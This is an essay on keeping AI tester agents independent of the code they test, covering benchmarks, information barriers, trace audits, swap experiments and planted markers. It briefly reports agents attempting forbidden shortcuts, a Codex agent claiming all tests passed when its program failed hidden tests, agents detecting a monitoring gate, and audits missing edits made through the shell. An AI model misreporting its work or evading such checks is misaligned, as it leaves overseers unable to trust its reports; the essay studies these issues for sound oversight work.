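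Skill at writing tests didn't predict the better pairing either. In a separate part of the study, models wrote tests without seeing or running any program, and 82.6% of Astra's tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 49.9% of Fable's. Yet the pair with Fable as tester did slightly better, with 6 failures in 85 runs, compared with 10 for the pair with Astra as tester. The coder's ability may have mattered more, or testers may need different skills when they can run the program.

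### Comparing the two experiments

Sion and April have the stronger design. They registered their hypotheses in advance, started every condition from the same program and compared two models in the same role. But their tasks were too easy for the implementer to make mistakes. Hamdi and colleagues used tasks where the implementer made plenty of mistakes, but they changed so many things at once that they can't tell which changes helped.

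Both studies found that agents often fail to test enough kinds of cases. Sion and April's result suggests that a fresh tester on the same model can fill many of these gaps. Shared errors were less common in FEM-Bench, but they are the strongest theoretical reason to use a different model. Neither study measured how often a fresh tester on the implementer's own model repeats the implementer's misreading, or how much less often a different model does.

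To find out, researchers could collect programs that are wrong because the implementer misread the specification, then have each one tested by the implementer's model and by a different model, both with and without the implementer's conversation. The models would need similar accuracy when working alone, and every tester would need the same budget. The researchers would then count the tests whose expected result matches the program's wrong output. A team could run a small version of the experiment on its own past bugs, which would also show whether a particular second model is accurate enough to be worth using.

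## What does a tester lose when the code is hidden?

Hiding the code keeps its mistakes out of the tests, but it also withholds facts a tester needs. To call the shop's discount function, the tester must know which file it is in, what it is called, and whether it takes euros or cents. In a larger shop, the test may first need a customer, a basket and a database. Projects often set these up with fixtures, which are reusable code or data that put a test into its starting state. The source code contains all of this information. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026), models that received only the start of a test guessed at methods and arguments, and some of their code didn't compile. Adding the method under test helped, but it gave them context for only that method.

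Code also shows which cases are worth testing. Suppose the implementer's function rounds prices to whole cents. An order of 100.05 euros costs 90.045 after the discount, so the result depends on the rounding rule. A tester who reads the function will probably notice this, but one who has only the specification may never try such an order. Consistent with this, Konstantinou and colleagues found that testers who had seen the code triggered faults at least as often as those who hadn't.

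The shop's specification doesn't mention rounding, so an isolated tester that does think of this case has to ask or guess between 90.04 and 90.05. A tester that can read the code doesn't have to guess, but it learns only what the implementer chose. If it copies that choice into a test, the choice becomes a requirement that nobody approved.

### The general case for shared context

Agents that work together make many small decisions that nobody writes down. If the implementer stores prices in cents and the tester assumes euros, the test fails even though both choices are reasonable. The tester would know about the decision if the two agents shared a conversation. Agents with separate conversations spend more time repairing mismatches when a project involves more of these decisions.

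*Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for sharing. Its system, TestAgent, has one agent that plans what to test, one that writes the tests and one that reviews them. All three use a graph of the project's classes, methods and existing tests, where they also save function summaries and failure analyses. Adding the graph improved line coverage by 22%, branch coverage by 25% and the mutation score by 27%. Coverage and mutation scores don't show whether the tests' expected results are right.

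TestAgent can find bugs even though it reads the code. When a test fails, three different models vote on whether the program is at fault. The system detected 154 real bugs with 92% precision, so it raised few false alarms, but precision doesn't measure how many bugs the tests missed because they expected the faulty result.

TestAgent's agents all work on the tests, so sharing context among them doesn't by itself give them access to an implementer's conversation. When a tester and an implementer share context, it can lead both to adopt the misreading "above 100" just as easily as the choice of cents. A team can get most of the benefit of shared context by writing down the decisions that have to match, such as units and function names, and giving both agents that document.

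### Five thousand requirements and their tests

How well can agents write tests without seeing the code they are testing? Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, built Req2Test-Bench to find out. It contains 5,086 pairs of a requirement and the test that the project's developers wrote for it, from eight open-source projects in five programming languages. The projects use behaviour-driven development, in which developers write each requirement as a short scenario and connect every line to test code. A scenario for the shop might be:

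```
Given an order of 100 euros
When the customer checks out
Then the amount to pay is 90 euros
```

The researchers checked that each scenario passed with its recovered test code and did not pass without it. Many scenarios share the same test code, so they used 2,051 scenarios in the evaluation to avoid near-duplicates.

The agent receives the scenario, the declarations of the methods that the developers' test calls to act and to check results, and one of two views of the project. In the target-hidden view, placeholders replace only the function bodies that produce the required behaviour. In the all-hidden view, they replace every production function body. Both views keep function declarations and the test suite's shared fixtures, test data and other infrastructure, but neither contains the developers' test code for any scenario. Agents can run commands, but they can't run the behaviour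 they are testing.

Afterwards, a program runs the finished test on the complete, correct code. A test that checks nothing would also pass, so Qi and colleagues also run each generated test on mutants, which are copies of the code with small deliberate faults. A test kills a mutant if it fails on it. A generated test is "kill-complete" if it passes on the correct code and kills every mutant that the developers' test kills, which is 121 mutants on average.

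The best-passing agent, Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote passing tests for 82.8% of the scenarios in the target-hidden view, but only 33.8% were kill-complete. This measure is strict because it requires tests to kill every mutant that the developers' tests killed, and the agent's passing tests killed 91% of them on average. Even if killing 95% counts as success, the agent's success rate is 53.9%, far below its pass rate. Most of the shortfall came from weak checks. Of the agent's passing but incomplete tests, 78% executed at least one of the faults they missed without failing.

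### Hiding the rest of the project as well

The table compares the two views for all eight combinations of agent and model. The figures are percentages of scenarios, averaged over the eight projects.

| Agent and model | Passing, target hidden | Passing, all hidden | Kill-complete, target hidden | Kill-complete, all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider, DeepSeek without reasoning | 9.7 | 9.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
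| OpenHands, DeepSeek without reasoning | 32.7 | 26.5 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Codex, DeepSeek without reasoning | 57.6 | 47.4 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Codex, DeepSeek | 82.8 | 75.4 | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 66.2 | 57.1 | 28.3 | 27.8 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Sol | 73.5 | 65.3 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek | 80.5 | 73.7 | 34.4 | 30.7 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 35.9 | 34.8 |

Hiding the rest of the code lowered the pass rate by up to 10.2 points but the kill-complete rate by at most 3.7. The surrounding code mainly helped agents write tests that run. For example, it shows when a class rejects an operation that its declaration seems to allow. With all the code hidden, errors from missing such details caused 34% of the failures for Codex with DeepSeek and 51% with GPT-6 Luna, compared with 13% and 32% in the target-hidden view. The loss also varied between projects. On CoreShop,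 an online-shop framework, the pass rates of the five combinations with high reasoning effort fell by 8 to 40 points.

The comparison doesn't measure what a tester loses when the function under test is hidden, because it is hidden in both views. Measuring that would require a third view with the function visible, in both a correct and a faulty version. Sion and April come closest, and their testers' detection rate for seeded faults was only about three points higher with correct code than with the specification alone.

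The agents in Req2Test-Bench also had less help than a real team could give them. Many of the failing tests called methods that don't exist or passed the wrong arguments. A program could run the tests in a separate container and report only these errors, so the tester could fix its calls without learning what the function returns.

### Missing setup and unstated outcomes

Qi and colleagues examined 200 passing tests, 40 from each of five combinations, to find out why they missed faults. They used rules and a language model to assign the causes, then checked the labels by hand. Depending on the combination, 90% to 99% of the tests fell short where the requirement didn't specify something.

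The most common problem was an ambiguous setup. One scenario for python-docx, a library for Word documents, needed a document with certain style settings. The developers' test loaded them from a file, while the agent's test constructed the object directly and so killed only 10 of the 110 mutants that the developers' test killed. In this project's scenarios where the developers' test opened a prepared file, 82% of the agent's passing tests that also opened a file were kill-complete, compared with 25% of those that built the starting state in code.

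Other requirements stated only part of the expected outcome. In 25 scenarios from a blockchain library, the requirement listed a few fields of a response, while the developers' tests compared the whole response. Only 9 of the 320 passing tests for these scenarios were kill-complete. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others may be fair tests of the written requirement, because the measure treats the developers' test as the standard even where it checks more than the requirement states.

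Hiding the target's code was often not the obstacle. In 120 of the 200 tests, the information the agent lacked was in files it could read, such as fixtures. In most of the others, it appeared only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark had removed. A real team can usually let its tester read older tests of other features, as long as it withholds tests the implementer has just written.

Better instructions recovered part of the loss. When Qi and colleagues told agents to set up each scenario with the project's own fixtures and helpers, the kill-complete rate rose by 6 to 15 points on 231 scenarios. In another trial, one of the researchers added the missing details to the requirements without naming any code. For Codex with GPT-6 Luna, the number of kill-complete tests rose from 2 to 14 on 17 scenarios whose outcomes had been unstated, and from 25 to 36 on 60 whose setup had been ambiguous.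 The researcher wrote these details to match the developers' tests, so someone writing the specification before any tests exist would probably achieve less.

An isolated tester therefore needs a more complete specification than the one-line rule in the shop example. It should describe the starting state and everything that must be true afterwards:

```
Setup:
Create orders with the existing test helper make_order.

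Required result:
An order of 100 euros or more costs 10% less.
A smaller order costs the full amount.
Round the amount to pay to the nearest cent, and round half a cent up.
The order total stored in the database stays the same.
```

An order of 100.05 euros must now cost 90.05, and the tester can work this out without the code. The specification's owner should add such details before the implementer starts. If somebody adds them later by reading the finished program, the specification will include any mistakes in the program.

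### Which declarations are safe to share?

Even a complete description of behaviour doesn't tell the tester the names of the functions to call. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task about reading type hints in Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution fails before any test runs if it gives that function another name or doesn't need such a function. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found that 35.5% had tests that enforced such implementation details. Developers had written these tests for one particular solution, so the problem also shows a drawback of basing tests on the code.

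The remedy is to agree on an interface before either agent starts. The benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) gives agents a list of requirements and the interface that its tests expect. Without this information, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved far fewer tasks, which the paper attributes to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions.

But an interface can also reveal the implementer's interpretation. The table shows two possible interfaces for the discount function. Both fit the faulty code, but only the second reveals the mistake.

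| Part of the interface | Neutral | Revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Function name | `price_after_discount` | `price_with_discount_above_100` |
| Parameters | `order_total: float` | `order_total: float, include_100: bool = False` |
| Error type | `InvalidOrderTotal` | `TotalNotAbove100` |
| Internal helper | left out | `_is_above_100` |

A tester that sees the name `price_with_discount_above_100` may well expect an order of exactly 100 euros to cost 100, even without reading the function's body. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly names influence models by showing them a program and two descriptions and asking which description was correct. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time, both with the original names and with placeholders such as `func0`. Its accuracy fell to 76% when the names came from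 the unrelated program that the wrong description belonged to. In a separate test, where models summarised programs, renaming the function harmed the summaries more than renaming a parameter or variable.

The larger models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may rely less on names. But the models studied followed a misleading name even though they could read the whole program. An isolated tester can check such a name only against the specification.

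Placeholder names such as `func0` would reveal nothing, but Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis found in a 2024 experiment that descriptive names can help a model judge expected results. The best name describes the task in the specification's own words. A name such as `discount_from_100` isn't a leak if the specification's owner chose it before any code existed, because it would be the same whatever the implementer wrote.

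The interface should also document which inputs the function accepts and which errors it raises, since declarations often omit these rules. For the shop, it could include the rule that a negative total raises `InvalidOrderTotal`. This rule, too, should come from the specification, not the finished function.

### Freezing some tests before opening the code

A tester who reads the code can try random inputs around the boundaries it sees there and test error handling that the specification only implies. A team can get these benefits and still have independent tests by following Sion and April's two phases: freeze the tests written from the specification, then let the tester read the code and add more.

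In the shop example, the frozen suite expects an order of 100 euros to cost 90. The tester then opens the faulty code and sees `order_total > 100`. If the tester adds a test that expects 100, the two tests contradict each other, and somebody has to consult the specification. Without the frozen test, the wrong test would pass. It also helps to run the frozen tests and correct the code before the tester opens it, so that the tester reads a program with fewer faults.

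Only the frozen tests are independent of the code. The added tests may repeat the code's mistakes, so a team should label them and report their results separately. For each added test, the tester should be able to name the sentence in the specification that justifies the expected value. If there isn't one, as with rounding in the original specification, the tester should ask the specification's owner instead of copying the program's answer.

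Sion and April suggest checking metamorphic relations, which compare the results of related inputs and need no exact expected value. The discount is a fixed percentage for every order of at least 100 euros, so doubling such an order should double its price. The faulty code charges 100 euros for an order of 100 and 180 for an order of 200, so it fails this check. The tester still has to take "at least 100" from the specification. If it takes "above 100" from the code, it will never compare these two orders.

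A tester that has read the code can also demand details the specification leaves open. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a task in the web framework Django to mark a feature as outdated. The test required exact warning text that the task never stated, so a correct solution with a different message would fail. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes how to loosen such tests. A test can check the type of an error instead of its full message, accept every valid value instead of one, ignore an order that the specification doesn't fix, or check public behaviour instead of a private helper. The loosened test must still check every requirement the specification states.

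### Choosing by the purpose of the test

The tester should sometimes see the code from the start, because taking expected results from code is a problem only when the test is meant to judge that code.

| Purpose of the test | Show the code? | Source of the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Check a new feature against its specification | Only after the first tests are frozen | Specification |
| Check a bug fix independently | Hide the faulty and the repaired function at first | Specification or approved bug report |
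| Reproduce a reported bug | Yes | The behaviour that the report calls for |
| Preserve behaviour while restructuring trusted code | Yes, the version before the change | Output of that version |
| Search for crashes or memory errors | Yes | A general rule, such as "the program must not crash" |

When a tester is looking for crashes, reading the code helps it find dangerous inputs, and a separate detector checks whether something went wrong. A mistake in the code therefore can't change the expected result.

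Regression tests for trusted code, like those EvoSuite generates, deliberately use the program's own output as the expected result. Suppose the shop's discount has worked correctly for years and an agent is about to restructure it. A tester can run the old version on orders of 99, 100 and 150 euros and save the results. If the new version charges full price for the 100-euro order, the test fails.

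*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a comparison close to this situation, in which models wrote tests after reading either the repaired or the buggy version of a program. Of the tests written from the repaired version, 8.5% passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one, compared with 3.0% of the tests written from the buggy version. Tests based on correct code can therefore catch a fault that a later change introduces, though most of these tests didn't.

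The tester should write its tests from the old version of the code, and the team should freeze them before the restructuring begins. If the tester reads the restructured version, it may record a new fault as behaviour to preserve. Even a program that has run for years may contain mistakes, so the team should label these tests as records of current behaviour. When one of them fails, the team should use the specification to decide whether the old result or the new one is wrong.

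## How can one tell whether a barrier held?

Calling an agent an "independent tester" and telling it not to read the implementation doesn't show that its tests are independent. The name removes nothing from the agent's context, and the agent may not have followed the instruction. If a test wrongly expects 100 euros for an order of exactly 100, the team can't tell from the setup alone whether the tester read the code, got the wrong rule from the orchestrator or misread the specification.

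Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written rules with enforcement. Coding agents worked in small repositories that offered forbidden shortcuts, such as a service route marked "do not use". Some repositories had a one-page file of rules. A gate, which was an ordinary program, blocked forbidden requests and logged them. Behind the gate, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules reduced the attempts. But Dhuri knows about all five because the gate kept a log, which a rules file can't do.

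Dhuri also treated the agents' own reports as unverified claims. In 11 of 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but its program passed fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. The team should likewise check a tester's statement that it never looked at the code.

### What to record

The record should let someone reconstruct everything in the tester's context and the order in which it arrived. In the shop example, each part could expose a different leak:

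| Record | Leak it could expose |
|---|---|
| Each agent's full input, including files that its software loads automatically | A handoff that says "Discount for orders over 100 is done" |
| Files read and the output of every tool | A search result that prints `order_total > 100` |
| Commands run | `git show implementer:pricing.py` |
| Versions of the specification, tests and code at each handoff | An expected value that changed from 90 to 100 after the code arrived |

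The tester's full input is easy to neglect because some of it, such as the orchestrator's message, arrives without the tester requesting it and so would not appear in a list of opened files. The agents must also be unable to edit the record. A hash of each file is enough to record its version and show later whether anyone changed it. Dhuri hashed the hidden tests before the first run for this purpose.

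Some checks can run before the tester starts. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared agents with different sets of tools. For one group of tasks, a program searched the working folder for answer files and cancelled the run if it found any. For the other group, the researchers reduced the git history to a single commit. Every run also started with a fresh configuration folder, so no saved session could carry over.

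### What a trace audit can miss

A trace audit searches the record of a run for actions that the barrier should have prevented. Its result depends on which actions the record includes. Codex has no setting to turn off its file-editing tool, so Yang and colleagues used the prompt to tell it not to use the tool. They then counted edit events in 110 run logs and found 7 with one restricted set of tools and 4 with the other, compared with 344 when Codex had its normal tools.

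The instruction seems to have kept Codex away from that tool. But the audit counted only registered edit events, which an agent doesn't produce when it changes a file through the shell. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their Codex results as conditional on the agent having complied. Similarly, an audit of what a tester reads will miss `cat pricing.py` and a test that prints the source file if it counts only calls to the file-reading tool.

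An audit can also be thorough but check the wrong thing. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) had agents at Google write tests for code in which developers had fixed 90 real bugs. The agents received the repaired code, but not the bug, the commit message or the diff of the fix. Agents that first wrote down what each function requires and guarantees detected 63.2% of the bugs in five attempts, while agents that wrote tests directly detected 53.4%.

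After each run, the researchers checked the agent's file operations and discarded the run if the agent had changed the source code. Without this check, an agent could damage the repaired code and make a test fail for the wrong reason, producing a false success. The paper reports no similar check of what the agents read, which a team would need to tell whether a tester saw the implementation.

Recording at the operating-system level closes some of these gaps. *AgentSight* (2025) points out that traces from an agent's own software miss actions outside its process, while system-level tools capture those actions but not their purpose. Pytest has to open `pricing.py` to run the function, so a log of opened files would look much the same whether a test only called the function or also printed its source for the tester to read. The team therefore needs the test output as well.

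Delays can also make leaks hard to trace. The implementer might start a script that copies its code to a shared folder, where the tester finds it an hour later. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) address such cases by assigning a label to each exchange with a model and attaching that label to the processes, files and network connections that follow from the exchange. If an unrelated process later uses one of those files, the label still links that use to the original exchange.

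Searches of the record also raise false alarms. Dhuri searched 807 step records for the locations of the hidden tests and got six matches, but no agent had read the tests in any of them. Three matches were tests that an agent had named `test_step3`. The other three came from agents that had listed the computer's running processes. The list didn't contain the hidden tests, but it revealed that a gate was on, which the agents weren't supposed to know. Somebody therefore has to read the matches, and may find a leak that nobody had anticipated.

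Even a complete trace shows only what reached the tester. A tester that has read the faulty condition may still expect 90 because the specification is clear. The team needs an experiment to find out whether seeing the code changed the tests.

### Swapping the implementation

The definition of independence suggests the experiment directly: change the code, keep everything else fixed and see whether the tests change. The team prepares two copies of the project. One contains the correct condition, `order_total >= 100`, and the other a seeded fault, `order_total > 100`. It runs the tester 20 times in each, always in a fresh context and with the same model, specification and interface. Then it compares the expected prices for an order of exactly 100 euros. The results might look like this invented example:

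| Expected price for an order of 100 euros | Runs with correct code | Runs with faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| 90 euros | 18 | 9 |
| 100 euros | 1 | 9 |
| No test of this order | 1 | 2 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the code made no difference. For 18 of 20 against 9 of 20, it is about 0.006, so the code is almost certainly influencing the tests. Without the three runs that never tested the boundary, the split is 18 of 19 against 9 of 18, and the p-value is about 0.003. The code therefore seems to affect the expected value the tester writes, not just whether it tests the boundary.

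A misreading that comes from an ambiguous specification lowers both rates equally, so it doesn't disturb this comparison.

If an orchestrator normally reads the code before it writes the tester's task, the swap has to happen before it reads, and it should do both steps separately in each copy. A team that reuses one handoff for all 40 runs would test only whether the tester reads the files, and would miss a leak through the orchestrator's wording.

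Nothing else should differ between the copies, since small details can change the results. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) reran a security benchmark after changing only the hash seed, a number internal to Python. This changed up to 17% of the results for an agent, because the seed affected the order in which the agent saw its tools. The overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. For a tester, the equivalent detail might be a folder name or the order of a file list. A team can estimate such effects by running two batches on the same code. It should also compare individual expected values, because an average across tests could hide changes that cancel out.

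Bounite and Iklassov explain why a few pairs of runs are not enough when the model's output is random. Suppose a tester expects 90 in 50% of runs with one program and in 60% with the other. Two runs with different programs will disagree half of the time, as will two runs with the first program. Detecting the difference therefore requires comparing frequencies over many runs.

The team should also choose the expected value before looking at the results. If it compares dozens of values and reports the most striking difference, that difference will often be due to chance. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) follows this rule in a similar privacy experiment, where customer profiles differ only in an income the model must not use. It specifies in advance which output fields to compare and runs each profile five times to measure ordinary variation.

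### What 20 runs cannot rule out

Suppose the result had been 18 of 20 with correct code and 16 of 20 with faulty code. The p-value is about 0.66, so there is no good evidence of a leak. But the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −13 to 33 percentage points, so a serious leak is still possible. Even a result of 18 of 20 in both copies would be compatible with a drop of about 21 points.

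With 20 runs per copy, the test detects only large effects. If the expected value is 90 in 18 of the runs with correct code, it must be 90 in at most 11 of the runs with faulty code for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A true drop in this share from 90% to 70% would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. To detect a drop from 90% to 80% four times out of five, a team would need more than 200 runs per copy.

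A null result also applies only to the fault the team seeded. The specification states the discount boundary clearly, so a tester may get it right even with the code open, but still copy the implementer's unstated rounding rule. A team learns more about the setup by seeding several faults, including some where the specification is less clear, than by repeating one fault hundreds of times. This many runs would be expensive for every task, but a team can do them once for each setup and again when it changes the model, the tools or the orchestrator's instructions.

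### Planting a marker

An easier test is to put something arbitrary in the code and search the tests for it. For example, the shop's function could give the error for a negative total the code 7319, which appears in neither the specification nor the interface. If a test expects 7319, the tester almost certainly got it from the implementation. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses the same idea to detect leaks of private data. It puts a secret marker in a source that the model should not see and includes a matching control without the marker.

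Failing to find the marker is only weak evidence of independence, although finding it is strong evidence of a leak. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026), a small language model played two roles, a proposer and a verifier, each with its own private reasoning. The verifier could access the proposer's private reasoning in one version, while a mask blocked direct access in the other. Lorup planted random strings and absurd claims in the proposer's reasoning. The verifier repeated none of them in either version, so the marker test couldn't distinguish open access from blocked access.

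Lorup then replaced one role's private reasoning with reasoning from another problem and measured whether the other role's original text became less likely. It did in 54.4% of cases with open access and 13.6% with the mask. The masked rate was 25.3% for replacing the proposer's reasoning and 2.0% for replacing the verifier's. This version of the swap test requires access to the model's probabilities. Much of the influence that remained with the mask came through the proposer's public statement, because the model had computed its internal representation of that statement with access to the private reasoning. Agents in separate sessions exchange only text, so information can't leak between them this way, but an orchestrator's summary can still pass on hidden information.

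A marker search can miss a leak because models have little reason to repeat an irrelevant string. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) reports that they normally ignore random strings in retrieved documents. Summaries can also remove a marker. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), fewer markers survived when a language model extracted the content of a web page, although each visible marker shown still survived more than 60% of the time. In the shop, the orchestrator could leave out the marker 7319 and still write "discount for orders over 100". The search would then find nothing, but the test would still expect the wrong price.

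An error code is therefore a better marker than a random comment, because a tester that has seen the code has some reason to check it. The team should also search the tester's recorded input. If 7319 appears there, the barrier failed, whether or not the tester used the number.

Comparing the wording of the code and the tests is less reliable. When Lorup counted the four-word or four-symbol phrases that both roles used, the result suggested 84% leakage even with the mask in place. Most of the overlap arose because both roles had derived the same formulas from the same problem. A tester and an implementer who share a specification will also use many of the same words.

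### Why coverage and pass rates do not reveal a leak

The independent and influenced suites for the discount function both test orders of 99, 100 and 150 euros and execute every line. The faulty program passes two of the three tests in the independent suite and all three in the influenced suite, so a team that judges the suites by pass rate would prefer the influenced one.

Mutation scores don't help here either. Zhao and colleagues point out that mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the existing program, so if that program is faulty, the team first has to exclude the tests that expose the fault.

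Running each finished test on both a correct program and one with a seeded fault is more informative:

| Correct program | Faulty program | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The test detects the fault |
| Pass | Pass | The test doesn't check the faulty behaviour |
| Fail | Pass | The test has a false oracle that enforces the fault |
| Fail | Fail | The test has some other false oracle, or doesn't run properly |

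Passing on the faulty program is weak evidence that the faulty code influenced a test, because the faulty and repaired programs agree on most inputs. Both charge 135 euros for an order of 150 euros, for example. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* criticizes an earlier measure by Huang and colleagues for this reason. That measure counted every test that passed on the faulty program as misguided, but most of those tests also passed on the repaired program. The newer paper counts only tests that pass on the faulty program and fail on the repaired one.

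False oracles can also arise without a leak. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), 2 of 15 sets of generated checks required an error for "IIII" and so rejected a correct program for reading Roman numerals. The team should therefore count false oracles in both copies of the swap experiment. A higher count when the faulty code is present suggests a leak, while similar counts in both copies suggest that the specification or the model is the cause.

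*TestSuiteBench* (2026) has a useful rule for deciding whether the test or the specification is at fault. Anyone who blames a test must quote the exact sentence of the specification that shows the test's expectation doesn't follow from it. A program rejects the verdict if the quotation doesn't match the specification word for word. If no sentence covers the behaviour, the specification's owner has to fill the gap.

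A matching error is stronger evidence of a leak when the tester is unlikely to have made it independently. "Above 100" is a natural misreading, so a single test that expects 100 could come from the code or from the tester's own mistake. If the seeded fault instead takes 11% off orders above 340 euros, no reading of the specification leads to that rule, and a test that expects it almost certainly copied the code. But a tester that has read such an odd rule may recognise it as a bug and ignore it, so an odd fault is less likely to expose a leak than a plausible one.

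### Testing the check itself

A check that never reports a leak gives the same result whether the barrier works or the check is broken. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when 19 models wrote verifiers, programs that decide whether a solution to a task is valid. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden test cases. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. Testing such a verifier only on invalid solutions would not reveal the fault.

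The agents could test their verifiers before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers, all written by GPT-6 Astra, to see why testing hadn't caught the faults. In eight cases, the agent tested its verifier only on valid solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. For one task in the web framework Django, the verifier wrongly rejected changes to files named `__init__.py`, but the agent's trial solution changed only `query.py`. More trials that left `__init__.py` files unchanged would not have exposed the mistake. In the other eight cases, the agent submitted its verifier without ever seeing it accept a valid solution. The researchers chose the 16 cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

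A team that confirms only that the tester can't open `pricing.py` in its own folder hasn't tested whether information leaks through the git history, the shared temporary folder or the orchestrator's message. It should put the faulty rule in each of these places, one at a time, and see whether the barrier blocks it or the audit reports it.

The swap experiment needs a similar control. The team can run it once without the barrier, so that the tester has the code in its context. If the expected prices then differ between the two copies, but don't differ with the barrier in place, the experiment can detect this leak and the barrier is probably stopping most of it. If they don't differ even without the barrier, the tester may be resistant to that fault or the sample may be too small, so the clean result with the barrier is only weak evidence that the barrier held.
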